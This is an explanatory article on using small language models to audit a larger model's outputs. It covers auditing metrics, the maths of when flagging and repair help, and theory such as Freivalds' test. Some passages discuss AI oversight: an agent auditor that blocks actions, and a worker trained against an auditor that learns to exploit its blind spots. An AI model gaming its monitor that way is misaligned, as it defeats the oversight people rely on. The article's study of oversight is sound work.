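# Using a Small Model to Audit a Larger Model's Work

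## What it means for a small model to audit a larger one

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce calculations, documents and code that often look right but are sometimes wrong. One way to catch the mistakes is to have a second model read the first one's output. The second model can be smaller and cheaper, and it can report what it finds and leave the corrections to a more capable model or person.

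Such a system has three roles. The worker produces the output. The auditor checks it and reports problems but changes nothing. The repairer acts on the report and may be the worker again, another strong model or a person.

### A faulty solution and four possible outputs

Suppose a worker gets this problem. A coat costs £200. A shop cuts the price by 20%, takes a further 10% off the reduced price at the till, and then adds 5% tax. What does the customer pay? The worker answers in five steps:

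1. 20% of £200 is £40.
2. The reduced price is £200 − £40 = £160.
3. The further discount is 10% of £200, which is £20.
4. The price before tax is £160 − £20 = £140.
5. The tax is 5% of £140, which is £7, so the customer pays £147.

Step 3 is wrong. The further discount applies to the reduced price, so it should be 10% of £160, or £16. Steps 4 and 5 contain no new mistakes, but their results are wrong because they depend on step 3. The right answer is £151.20.

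An auditor could supply a verdict (the solution is wrong), a location (step 3), an explanation (the worker took the discount off the original price) and a corrected version (steps 3 to 5 rewritten, ending in £151.20). Detection without repair leaves out the corrected version. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, ask their auditors for a verdict, the first wrong step, a confidence level, an error type and at most forty words of evidence. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an auditor for computer programs that returns a verdict, a diagnosis and a test input meant to make the faulty program fail. The test input is useful for repair because the repairer can run the program on it to check whether the reported fault is real.

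An auditor can get one of these outputs right and another wrong. It might correctly reject the coat solution but argue that the tax should come before the discounts, which would not change the total. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers studying the oversight of strong models have mostly scored the yes-or-no verdict and paid much less attention to whether the judge found the true flaw. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports models that were better at recognising a flawed answer than at describing the flaw.

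Repair also depends on what the flag contains. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a model rewrote its answers about chemicals and materials after a checker flagged them. The rewriting fixed 80–97% of the flagged errors when the flag included the correct value from a database, while 46% of the rewritten answers were correct when the flag said only that the answer was unreliable. The two kinds of flag came from different detectors, so some of that gap may reflect harder cases, and supplying the correct value is already most of a repair. Still, a flag without the correct value clearly leaves much of the repair to the model, and *RAudit* (2026), a study of errors in causal reasoning, found that about half of the detected errors remained after the attempt to fix them.

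### Where the flag goes

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends its flag to a strong repairer. The repairer receives the coat solution with a note that step 3 uses the wrong base for the discount, and redoes the last three steps. If the auditor flags a correct solution, the repairer wastes an attempt and may make a harmful repair, which turns a right answer into a wrong one.

In other systems, the auditor checks the worker's actions before they take effect. Suppose the worker is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, and it is about to charge the customer's card £147. The auditor blocks the charge and gives a reason, and the worker has to find another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the coding agent Claude Code that works roughly like this, with a person taking over after repeated blocks. A blocked action never happens,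 so nobody has to repair it, but the job may stay unfinished if the worker finds no acceptable alternative.

An auditor can also act as a screen, with a stronger checker or a person deciding the doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyse this arrangement mathematically in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A quick check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers that score above an upper cut-off and rejects those below a lower one. It escalates everything in between, meaning it sends those answers to a more demanding check, such as an expert's inspection.

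Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule with two cut-offs is the best available when the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right. Calibration alone does not make a screen useful, though. If 70% of a worker's answers are right, a checker that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores also need to fall near 0 or 1 often enough to settle cases without the expensive check. An auditor in this position only has to score the coat solution as uncertain, without locating step 3, and a needless doubt leads to one extra check.

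All three arrangements differ from self-correction, in which one model writes the answer, reviews it and rewrites it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes prompted self-correction as unreliable without outside feedback and notes that models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing. In the coat example, a worker that misread "the reduced price" the first time may well misread it again on review. The boundary is not always sharp. The code reviewer in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, has a separate task from OpenAI's code-writing model but is the same underlying model.

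### What "weak" can mean

"Weak auditor" has several meanings. The simplest is small size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training. Another is low ability at the task. Recchia and colleagues suggest choosing weak judges by ability, so that a model that does poorly on a particular set of problems can serve as the weak judge of a model that does well on it.

A third meaning is reasoning budget, or how much a model may write before it answers. A very large model that must reply with a single "yes" or "no" is weak in this sense. An auditor may also have less context than the worker. A code auditor, for example, might see only the lines that changed, while the worker had the whole program. Designers sometimes restrict access on purpose, for instance by hiding the worker's commentary so that it cannot sway the auditor.

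Kiyani and colleagues use "weak verification" even more broadly, to mean any easily obtained signal of correctness. Their examples include self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree.

An auditor can be weaker than the worker in one of these senses but not in another. A small model that sees the whole program may notice something that a large model reading a fragment cannot, so a result about small auditors need not hold for large ones on a tight budget. Many auditing experiments used auditors that were no weaker than the worker in any sense, so it always matters which model audited which.

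### Recall, false alarms and precision

Suppose an auditor reads ten solutions like the one above. Four are wrong and six are right.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Right solutions | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Recall, the share of wrong solutions that the auditor flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions that it flags, is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A repairer who sees only the flagged solutions can learn the precision but cannot know about the wrong solution that the auditor missed.

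If the same auditor is now told to flag only solutions it is nearly certain are wrong, it might flag two, both of them wrong. Precision rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate falls to zero, but recall drops to 50%. The auditor's threshold, the amount of suspicion it needs before it flags a solution, has risen, but it may be no better at telling right from wrong. Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that a lower false-alarm rate in their own measurements can mean either better judgement or more reluctance to flag, and that only a count of the errors caught can distinguish the two.

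### Reasons for dividing the work

The usual argument for the split is that checking work takes less effort than producing it. Trębacz and colleagues observe that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. Speed is a related reason, because a quick check can run on every output, which Kiyani and colleagues point out is not possible with expert inspection.

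Models can produce code faster than people can read it, and people who must approve one routine request after another stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.

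Auditing with a different model also adds independence, since that model may not share the worker's blind spots. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes a small example from a project in which AI agents turn ordinary software into practice environments for other agents. One model built an environment around an investigation tool called Visallo, and then that model and a different one each audited the result. Both noticed that several tasks relied on data nobody had loaded. The different model found three further problems, including a file that was not in the folder the instructions named. This is one anecdote, and a second audit by the original model might also have found something new. The example supports using a different model as the auditor, but that model need not be smaller.

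### Is checking easier than doing?

None of these reasons helps if the auditor cannot recognise an error when it sees one. People disagree about how much understanding that takes.

One side holds that checking is easier than doing, so a weak auditor can suffice. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the principle in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, partly by citing peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time, although committees deciding at random would also agree more than half the time because the conference rejects most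 papers. Leike also lists exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check, and that rewriting suspicious code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw hidden in it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides more direct evidence about language models. Three models solved hard mathematics problems and then marked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct marks. The models consistently marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper suggests that auditors may not need to be as powerful as the strongest workers. I would put less weight on this comparison than it seems to deserve, if only because the two shares would be equal for a model that simply approved every step.

 

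Nor does it involve a weak auditor, since each model marked its own work.

Others argue that an auditor must understand the work almost as well as its author. In the 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that most of the goods in his house are probably bad in ways he has never noticed, because he does not know what to look for. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI. One commenter disagreed, replying that a buyer can make a good purchase without finding every possible improvement. Another observed in support that a checker, unlike an author, cannot limit the work to what they understand.

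Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model the sceptical position. Their judge has no answer key, so it solves the problem itself and approves the worker's answer only if the two agree. On questions with four options, a judge that solves 70% of them wrongly flags 30% of right answers. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it agrees with a given wrong answer 10% of the time, so its recall (the share of wrong answers it flags) is 90%. A judge that guesses flags 75% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, so its flags carry no information. With *k* possible answers, the judge must solve more than 1 in *k* of the questions for its flags to be informative. If judge and worker tend to choose the same wrong option, as models with similar training may, recall is lower than this calculation suggests.

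In this model, a judge that solves 70% of the questions is useful, but it is a poor auditor of a very good worker. If the worker gets 90 of 100 answers right, the judge catches 9 of the 10 errors but also wrongly flags 27 of the correct answers.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the judge has nothing else to go on. They accept that checking is easier when the auditor has a marking scheme, outside evidence or a simple local test, such as checking the units or a single step of a proof. In the coat problem, an auditor that sees only "£147" has to solve the whole problem, while one that sees all five steps only has to compare step 3 with the words "off the reduced price". But someone must first decide what counts as right, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the advantage of checking over doing does not extend to writing the standard. *Variation in Verification*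 (2025) found that errors become harder to catch as the model making them improves.

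## Why finding a fault can be easier than fixing it in theory

Some of the confidence in weak auditors comes from proofs in computer science that, for certain tasks, checking an answer takes less computation than producing it. A well-known example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

### Freivalds' test

To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Each sum is one entry of the product. For matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, this takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* is 1,000. Faster methods lower the exponent, and *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gąsieniec, Levcopoulos and colleagues, 2016) gives the lowest known exponent as about 2.37.

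Suppose a worker claims that an *n*-by-*n* table C is the product of tables A and B. The auditor picks a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times *r*. Multiplying a table by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so the test takes about 3*n*², or three million when *n* is 1,000.

Here is a small case. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns (19, 22) and (43, 51). The auditor could draw any of four columns:

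| *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Two of the four draws expose the error, and the chance of detection is at least 1/2 whatever the errors in C are. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one position in *r*. If the rest of *r* stays fixed, changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by exactly the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero both times. A single trial therefore misses the fault with probability at most 1/2. With a fresh random column each time, *k* trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 trials. A correct product always passes.

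### The cost of repairing the product

A failed test does not give the correct product. In the draw (1, 1), the second row of C adds up to 94 when it should add up to 93. The 51 may need to be 50, the 43 may need to be 42, or both may be wrong. The draw (0, 1) does show which entry is wrong, but only because it picks out a single column. In a table with a thousand columns, a random draw adds together about five hundred of them.

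The repairer could multiply the matrices again, but Gąsieniec and colleagues show that this is often unnecessary. If exactly one entry is wrong, the auditor can use a column of ones. The results then differ in the row that contains the error, and recomputing that row takes another *n*² multiplications, so repair takes about as much computation as detection. The shortcut relies on there being only one error, because an entry that is 1 too high would cancel out another in the same row that is 1 too low.

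One randomised method for correcting an *n* × *n* matrix product takes roughly *n*² + *kn* steps to fix *k* wrong entries, ignoring logarithmic factors. When *n* is 1,000, fixing a thousand wrong entries adds about a million steps, no more than the test itself takes. If all million entries are wrong, the formula gives a billion steps, and one might as well redo the multiplication. How much more work repair takes than detection therefore depends on how many entries are wrong. *Correcting matrix products over the ring of integers* (2023) also extends Freivalds' test from detection to repair, using several columns to locate and correct the wrong entries.

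The fast check also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Programs that look for shortest routes use a different matrix product, which replaces multiplication with addition, and addition with taking the smaller of two numbers. Freivalds' argument relies on subtracting one result from the other, but taking the smaller of two numbers can't be reversed the way addition can. Gąsieniec and colleagues note that this product can be checked in substantially less than *n*³ time only if there is an equally large speed-up for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which nobody has found.

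### Detecting and correcting flipped bits

Someone repairing a matrix product still has A and B and can always redo the multiplication, but someone receiving a message over a noisy line may not have enough information to repair it.

Suppose a sender adds a parity bit to the bits 1011, chosen to make the number of ones even, and transmits 10111. If one bit flips and 10011 arrives, the receiver counts three ones and detects an error. But five valid messages are one flip away from 10011, one for each position, so the receiver can't determine which one was sent, however much computation it does.

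The general rule uses the minimum distance *d* of a code, the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. A receiver can detect up to *d* − 1 flips, because it takes at least *d* flips to turn one valid message into another. To correct a message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one, which is certain to be the original only if fewer than *d*/2 bits have flipped. The receiver can therefore correct only up to (*d* − 1)/2 flips, rounded down. The parity code has distance 2, so it detects one flip and corrects none. Sending every bit three times gives distance 3, so the receiver can detect two flips or correct one.

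Using the code to correct errors also reduces the number it can reliably detect. Suppose the sender transmits 000 and two bits flip, so the receiver gets 110. A receiver that only detects errors will ask for the message again. A receiver that corrects them will choose 111, the nearest valid message, and deliver the wrong bit without warning. Similarly, an auditor can have enough evidence to reject an answer but not enough to correct it.

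### Checking and correcting programs

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a general theory of such tests. A program checker examines a program's answer to one input. It may run the program on other inputs, but it cannot inspect the program's code, and it must be simpler than any known program for the task. If the answer is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability, but it does not have to find the bug. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer with high probability.

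A standard example is deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Suppose a program answers that networks X and Y differ. The checker picks X or Y at random, shuffles the names, and runs the program to see whether the shuffled network matches X. If X and Y differ, a correct program will identify the checker's pick every time. If they are identical, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program will be right only half the time. After twenty rounds, the checker will almost certainly catch a wrong answer, even though it has no method of its own for comparing networks.

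Sometimes repair also takes little computation, even when nobody knows where the fault lies. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises a method by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld that tests whether a program is right on most inputs and then uses it to get right answers on the others. Suppose a program should multiply a digit by 3 and keep the last digit of the result. It works except on 4, where it returns 1 instead of 2. To correct this answer, the method adds a random digit, say 7, to 4 and keeps the last digit of the sum, which is 1. It then runs the program on 1 and on 7, gets 3 and 1, and subtracts the second result from the first to get 2. Eight of the ten possible random digits give the right answer, so a majority vote over several draws is reliable.

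This works because the function's value at the sum of two inputs equals the sum of its values at each input. Questions given to language models rarely have a rule like this connecting their answers. Rewording the coat problem from the previous section and asking again looks similar, but the worker may misread "the reduced price" in every version.

### Workers that supply evidence

Checking is easier when the worker supplies evidence with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes algorithms that produce, along with each answer, a witness, meaning an easily checked proof that the answer is right. Mehlhorn's lecture slides of the same title give a simple example, which in everyday terms is deciding whether guests can be seated at two tables so that no two who quarrel sit together. If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan, and if it is no,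 the witness is an odd number of guests who form a ring in which each quarrels with the next, such as three people who all dislike one another. The checker can confirm either witness without searching for a plan itself.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) describes how this idea spread through LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. An early LEDA program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines wrongly rejected some networks. From about 1995, the developers rewrote the library's algorithms to supply witnesses. By 2010, no one had found an error in its network programs for several years, despite heavy use. The checkers were also much smaller than the programs they checked. For example, the program that finds the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 330 lines, while its checker has a few dozen.

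Witnesses make faults easier to detect, but they do not make a rejection more informative for whoever has to fix the fault. As *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) points out, a rejection means either that the answer is wrong or that the witness fails to prove it, so a correct answer with a bad witness is also rejected.

The written steps of the coat solution are a little like a witness, and researchers have trained language models to write answers that weaker models can check more easily. But unlike a valid odd ring of quarrels, which is a proof, a model's explanation can sound convincing without proving anything.

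### Checking each step of a long solution

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a worker that writes its solution one step at a time. They assume only that, whenever the steps so far are correct, the worker has at least some fixed chance α of writing a correct next step. If α is one half and the solution has 20 steps, a worker on its own may finish correctly only about once in a million attempts.

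Now suppose an auditor reliably accepts or rejects each step as it appears, and the worker may try each step up to ten times. The worker then completes about 98% of its solutions, with around 40 tries per solution across all steps. The auditor only has to judge each step, because the worker repairs a rejected step by trying it again.

In the paper, the auditor also has to learn from an expert's labels. According to the theorem, unless training was unlucky, the system gives a wrong solution with probability at most ε_s, which depends on how many wrong steps the auditor can accept while learning. The system answers "I don't know" with probability at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ. Here γ is the share of problems on which the worker meets the condition, ε_c depends on how many correct steps the auditor can reject while learning, and δ is a small allowance for problems on which the worker meets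 the condition but runs out of tries before writing a correct step. In the simplest version of the model, false alarms lead to unfinished work and missed errors lead to wrong answers.

Training an auditor that never accepts a wrong step can be very slow. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate checking rules and one of them is correct. An auditor that follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. An auditor that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule marks it as wrong. In the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes, all false alarms. Balcan and colleagues show that in that same worst case, allowing the auditor to accept one wrong step cuts the total to one mistake.

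False alarms can also cause missed errors if the worker reacts to them. The paper constructs a worker that, after a wrongful rejection, starts proposing a faulty step it would otherwise almost never propose. If an auditor is trained only on a perfect auditor's sessions, its training data doesn't include that step, because a perfect auditor makes no wrongful rejections. Training the auditor on sessions that include its own mistakes largely avoids the problem.

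All of this assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that an expert can label the steps. It also assumes that a "correct" step both follows from the earlier ones and can still lead to a finished solution, which is difficult for an auditor to judge. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that having an easy way to check finished answers does not guarantee an efficient way to check steps by this standard.

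The proof uses a puzzle with on-off switches and a formula that the final setting must satisfy. Anyone can check a finished setting by putting it into the formula. Suppose the formula is "switch 1 is on, or the other switches satisfy ψ", where ψ is some complicated condition. Turning switch 1 on solves the puzzle at once. Turning it off, if the worker proposes that instead, is a good step only if some setting of the other switches satisfies ψ. Determining whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. An efficient auditor that never rejected good steps and caught bad ones with even a modest probability would give a fast randomised method for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

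The two papers are compatible, because Balcan and colleagues assume that work can be checked step by step, which some tasks do not allow. Steps that are valid but don't help complete the task are hard to catch. Step 3 of the coat solution contradicts the wording of the problem, and an auditor can see that without solving the rest. But when an agent picks an unsuitable database at the start of a software project, the choice contradicts nothing, and an auditor may need as much planning ability as the worker to recognise the mistake.

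Even a perfect auditor cannot help if the worker never produces a right answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, make eight attempts at each of 500 software-repair tasks. Single attempts solved 67.0% of the tasks, and using model judges to select among the attempts raised that to 76.4%. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts passed the hidden tests, so better judging could not have solved those tasks.

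### What language-model auditors lack

Freivalds' test has an exact specification, which is that every entry of C must equal the corresponding entry of the true product. A good summary of a contract has no comparable specification, and even a program's tests usually cover only part of what its users want.

The guarantee also covers every possible wrong product, including one designed to pass the test, provided the worker has no access to the random column in advance. If the worker in the small example had access to the auditor's column, (1, 1), it could return (42, 51) as its second row. Those numbers add up to 93, so the test would pass. When the auditor is a language model, its weaknesses do not change at random between checks, and a worker trained to satisfy that auditor may learn to exploit them. The auditor's error rate is an average over some set of test cases and may be much higher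 on other work.

Repetition is also less useful. Suppose an auditor misses 30% of errors. Three independent readings together miss only 2.7%, but if the auditor overlooks the same errors every time, three readings still miss 30%. Freivalds' test uses new random columns for each run, which makes the runs independent. Asking the same model again doesn't guarantee independence. Sunkaraneni and colleagues assume independent readings in their theorem on repeated checking. In its main version, they also assume that the auditor never rejects a good step, though they note that this is not a claim about real models. If an auditor does reject good steps, repetition can make it reject more of them. For example, if each reading rejects 5% of good steps and any one of ten independent readings can veto a step, the auditor will reject about 40% of good steps.

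The theorems therefore give little direct support for relying on an auditor that only reads an answer and forms an opinion. They give more support when the auditor can check part of the work exactly, such as by recomputing a total or confirming that a quoted sentence appears in its source. For everything else, the evidence has to come from measurement, including comparisons of how well models solve problems with how well they check solutions.

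### Faults that are hard to find and easy to fix

Finding a fault is sometimes harder than fixing it. Suppose a worker claims that no setting of the switches satisfies ψ. If the claim is false, an auditor can correct it by changing "no setting" to "some setting", but showing that it is false generally means finding such a setting, which the worker failed to do. An auditor faces a similar difficulty when a worker reports that a program has no security holes.

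A wrong sign in a long proof is a more ordinary case. The reader may have to check hundreds of lines to find it, but the correction is a single character, provided the later lines still hold. The LEDA checker for non-overlapping pairs had a similar fault. Its developers had thought the checker so simple that its correctness was evident. More than a decade later, Abdulaziz and colleagues report, an attempt to verify it formally revealed that it never checked whether the pairs it received were connected in the network. A few extra lines of code would add that check.

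The errors in the earlier examples are also easy to fix once someone knows where they are. A repairer who knows which entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 product is wrong can recompute it with a thousand multiplications, while the test that revealed an error somewhere in the table took three million. A receiver who knows which bit flipped only has to flip it back. An auditor that locates an isolated slip therefore leaves the repairer little to do. But if the worker chose the wrong method from the start, the auditor may be able to show this with one failed test, and the repairer still has to find a method that works.

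## When a flag does more good than harm

Because false alarms can lead to harmful repairs, an audit raises accuracy only if successful repairs outnumber harmful ones.

### Counting repairs and harmful repairs

Let *p* be the worker's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The auditor flags a share *R* of the wrong outputs (its recall) and a share *F* of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate). The repairer fixes a flagged wrong output with probability *r* and damages a flagged correct output with probability *h*.

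A wrong output becomes right only if the auditor flags it and the repair succeeds, which adds *pRr* to accuracy. A right output becomes wrong only if the auditor flags it and the repairer damages it, which takes away (1 − *p*)*Fh*. The net change in accuracy is

*pRr* − (1 − *p*)*Fh*.

Suppose a worker produces 1,000 outputs and gets 5% of them wrong. The auditor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 60% of repairs succeed. Of the 50 wrong outputs, the auditor flags 40 and the repairer fixes 24. Of the 950 right outputs, the auditor flags 95. Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, so precision is about 30%. Accuracy stays at 95% if the repairer damages 24 of those 95 right outputs, which is an *h* of about 25%. Accuracy rises to about 96.5% if *h* is 10% and falls to about 92.7% if *h* is 50%.

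*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* derives the same formula and applies it to a checker that looks up claims in databases. Before the audit, 22% of the molecular formulas in the models' answers were wrong. The checker caught 82% of these errors and the models fixed 97% of those, which should leave about 4.5% wrong if no repair does harm. The measured figure was 4%. The catch and fix rates came from the same runs as this result, which makes the agreement less impressive.

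Equivalently, as *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows, acting on flags raises accuracy only if precision exceeds *h*/(*r* + *h*). In the paper's experiment, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small 2023 model, answered 1,319 school mathematics questions. A simple classifier flagged 540 of the answers, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 88%. The model then retried the flagged questions. It corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of eight correct answers, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

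Because so few repairs succeeded, the break-even precision was 86%. Hegde estimates that a detector with no false alarms would have gained 66 answers from the same number of retries, and that doubling the repair rate would have gained as many.

### Why better workers are harder to help

If the worker gets only 1% of its outputs wrong and the auditor and repairer stay the same, the auditor flags 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and the repairer fixes about 5. But the auditor also flags 99 of the 990 right outputs, so the break-even *h* drops to about 5%. Bringing it back to 25% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2%. If the worker made no errors, an audit could not improve its outputs and might make them worse.

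*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives real counts that show the effect of the worker's error rate. The models in that study revised all their own answers, with no auditor choosing which ones to revise, so R and F were both 100%.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35% (381) | 35% (122) |
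| Right answers damaged | 19% (44) | 5% (159) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model fixed the same share of its errors and made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still fell because it had so many right answers to begin with. The tasks differ, so the comparison shows how the arithmetic works, not which model is better.

Solving the formula for *p* shows that an audit helps when the error rate is above *Fh*/(*Rr* + *Fh*). Guo, Liang and colleagues use this rule in *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) to decide which answers to repair. Their models answered questions about company finances and then checked their own drafts. An ordinary check-and-revise step recovered 8.1% of the facts that were missing or wrong and damaged 6.7% of those that were right. At those rates, revision helps only if more than about 45% of the required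 facts are missing or wrong.

Their own method estimates how much of each draft is missing or wrong and leaves the draft alone if the estimate is below the break-even point. It also limits what a repair may change. Across all drafts, it recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones.

Repeating the audit does not fix a bad combination. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards *Rr*/(*Rr* + *Fh*) from wherever it starts. With the auditor from the example and an *h* of 50%, the limit is about 91%, so a worker that starts at 95% gets worse with each round. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive the equivalent limit for a repairer that revises everything. They also warn that the auditor may accept a growing share of outputs while true accuracy falls, which can happen if the auditor becomes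 more lenient.

### Discrimination and threshold

An auditing model can have a lower false-alarm rate because it is better at telling errors from correct work or because it needs stronger evidence before it flags anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two causes.

Imagine that the auditor gives every output a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The scores of right outputs form a bell curve, and the scores of wrong outputs form another of the same width, centred higher. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the auditor is reluctant to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas, which in the notation used here are

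*d′* = z(R) − z(F) and *c* = −½[z(R) + z(F)].

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 80% of the area under the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, so z(80%) is 0.84. Similarly, z(10%) is −1.28. The auditor in the example therefore has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and a *c* of about 0.2. An auditor that flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of zero.

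Suppose a new version of this auditor has a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 10%. Whether it is any better depends on its recall:

| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| New, better discrimination | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| New, same discrimination | 53% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| New, worse discrimination | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

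Someone who saw only the false alarms could not tell the three new versions apart. Mazaheri and Mazaheri observed a real case in which false alarms fell and *c* rose with no detectable change in *d′*. High recall alone is just as uninformative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models caught over 99% of the errors, but one also rejected between 58% and 96% of the correct recommendations, depending on how much detail the recommending assistant appeared to give about its work.

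*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with equal discrimination can have different thresholds and therefore need different remedies. Rewording the instructions may be enough to move a threshold. Trębacz and colleagues did this with OpenAI's code reviewer, using instructions that ranged from reporting only critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible. When they let the reviewer see the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

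Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile. If *h* is 20% and the worker gets 5% of 1,000 outputs wrong, the original auditor adds 5 right answers, while the version with the same discrimination but a higher threshold adds 12. If the worker gets only 1% wrong, the original auditor loses 15 right answers and the stricter one loses about 1.

At the best threshold, the auditor flags an output whenever that output's chance of being wrong exceeds *h*/(*r* + *h*), which is 25% here. This is Hegde's fraction, applied to each output instead of to the average flag. For the worker with a 1% error rate, even that threshold gains only about one right answer per thousand. These figures assume equal bell curves and rates of repair and damage that do not depend on which outputs the auditor flags, and both assumptions may be false for real auditors.

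### Accept, reject or escalate

Kiyani and colleagues' policy uses two score cut-offs and escalates cases that fall between them. If the scores are calibrated probabilities of being right, the cut-offs can be calculated from the losses assigned to the possible outcomes.

Suppose a strong check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one as a loss of 5. Accepting an answer with a score of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, which is less than the loss from a strong check. Accepting has the lowest expected loss for scores above 0.9, rejecting has the lowest below 0.2, and the strong check has the lowest in between.

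Real scores are often not calibrated, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the cut-offs as it runs. The operator sets what share of wrong answers the system may accept, and what share of right answers it may reject, without a strong check. If a strong check finds a wrong answer above the upper cut-off, the algorithm raises that cut-off. It also sends a few randomly chosen clear-cut cases to the strong check, because the wrong answers it accepts would otherwise go undetected.

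Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both error rates stay within their targets plus an allowance. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the worker or the quality of the cheap check. But the allowance can be large. If the system rechecks 10% of clear-cut cases, with 95% confidence and one of the paper's typical settings for the size of each adjustment, the allowance is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. The measured rates were much closer to target. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, they finished within one point of targets of 5% and 20%.

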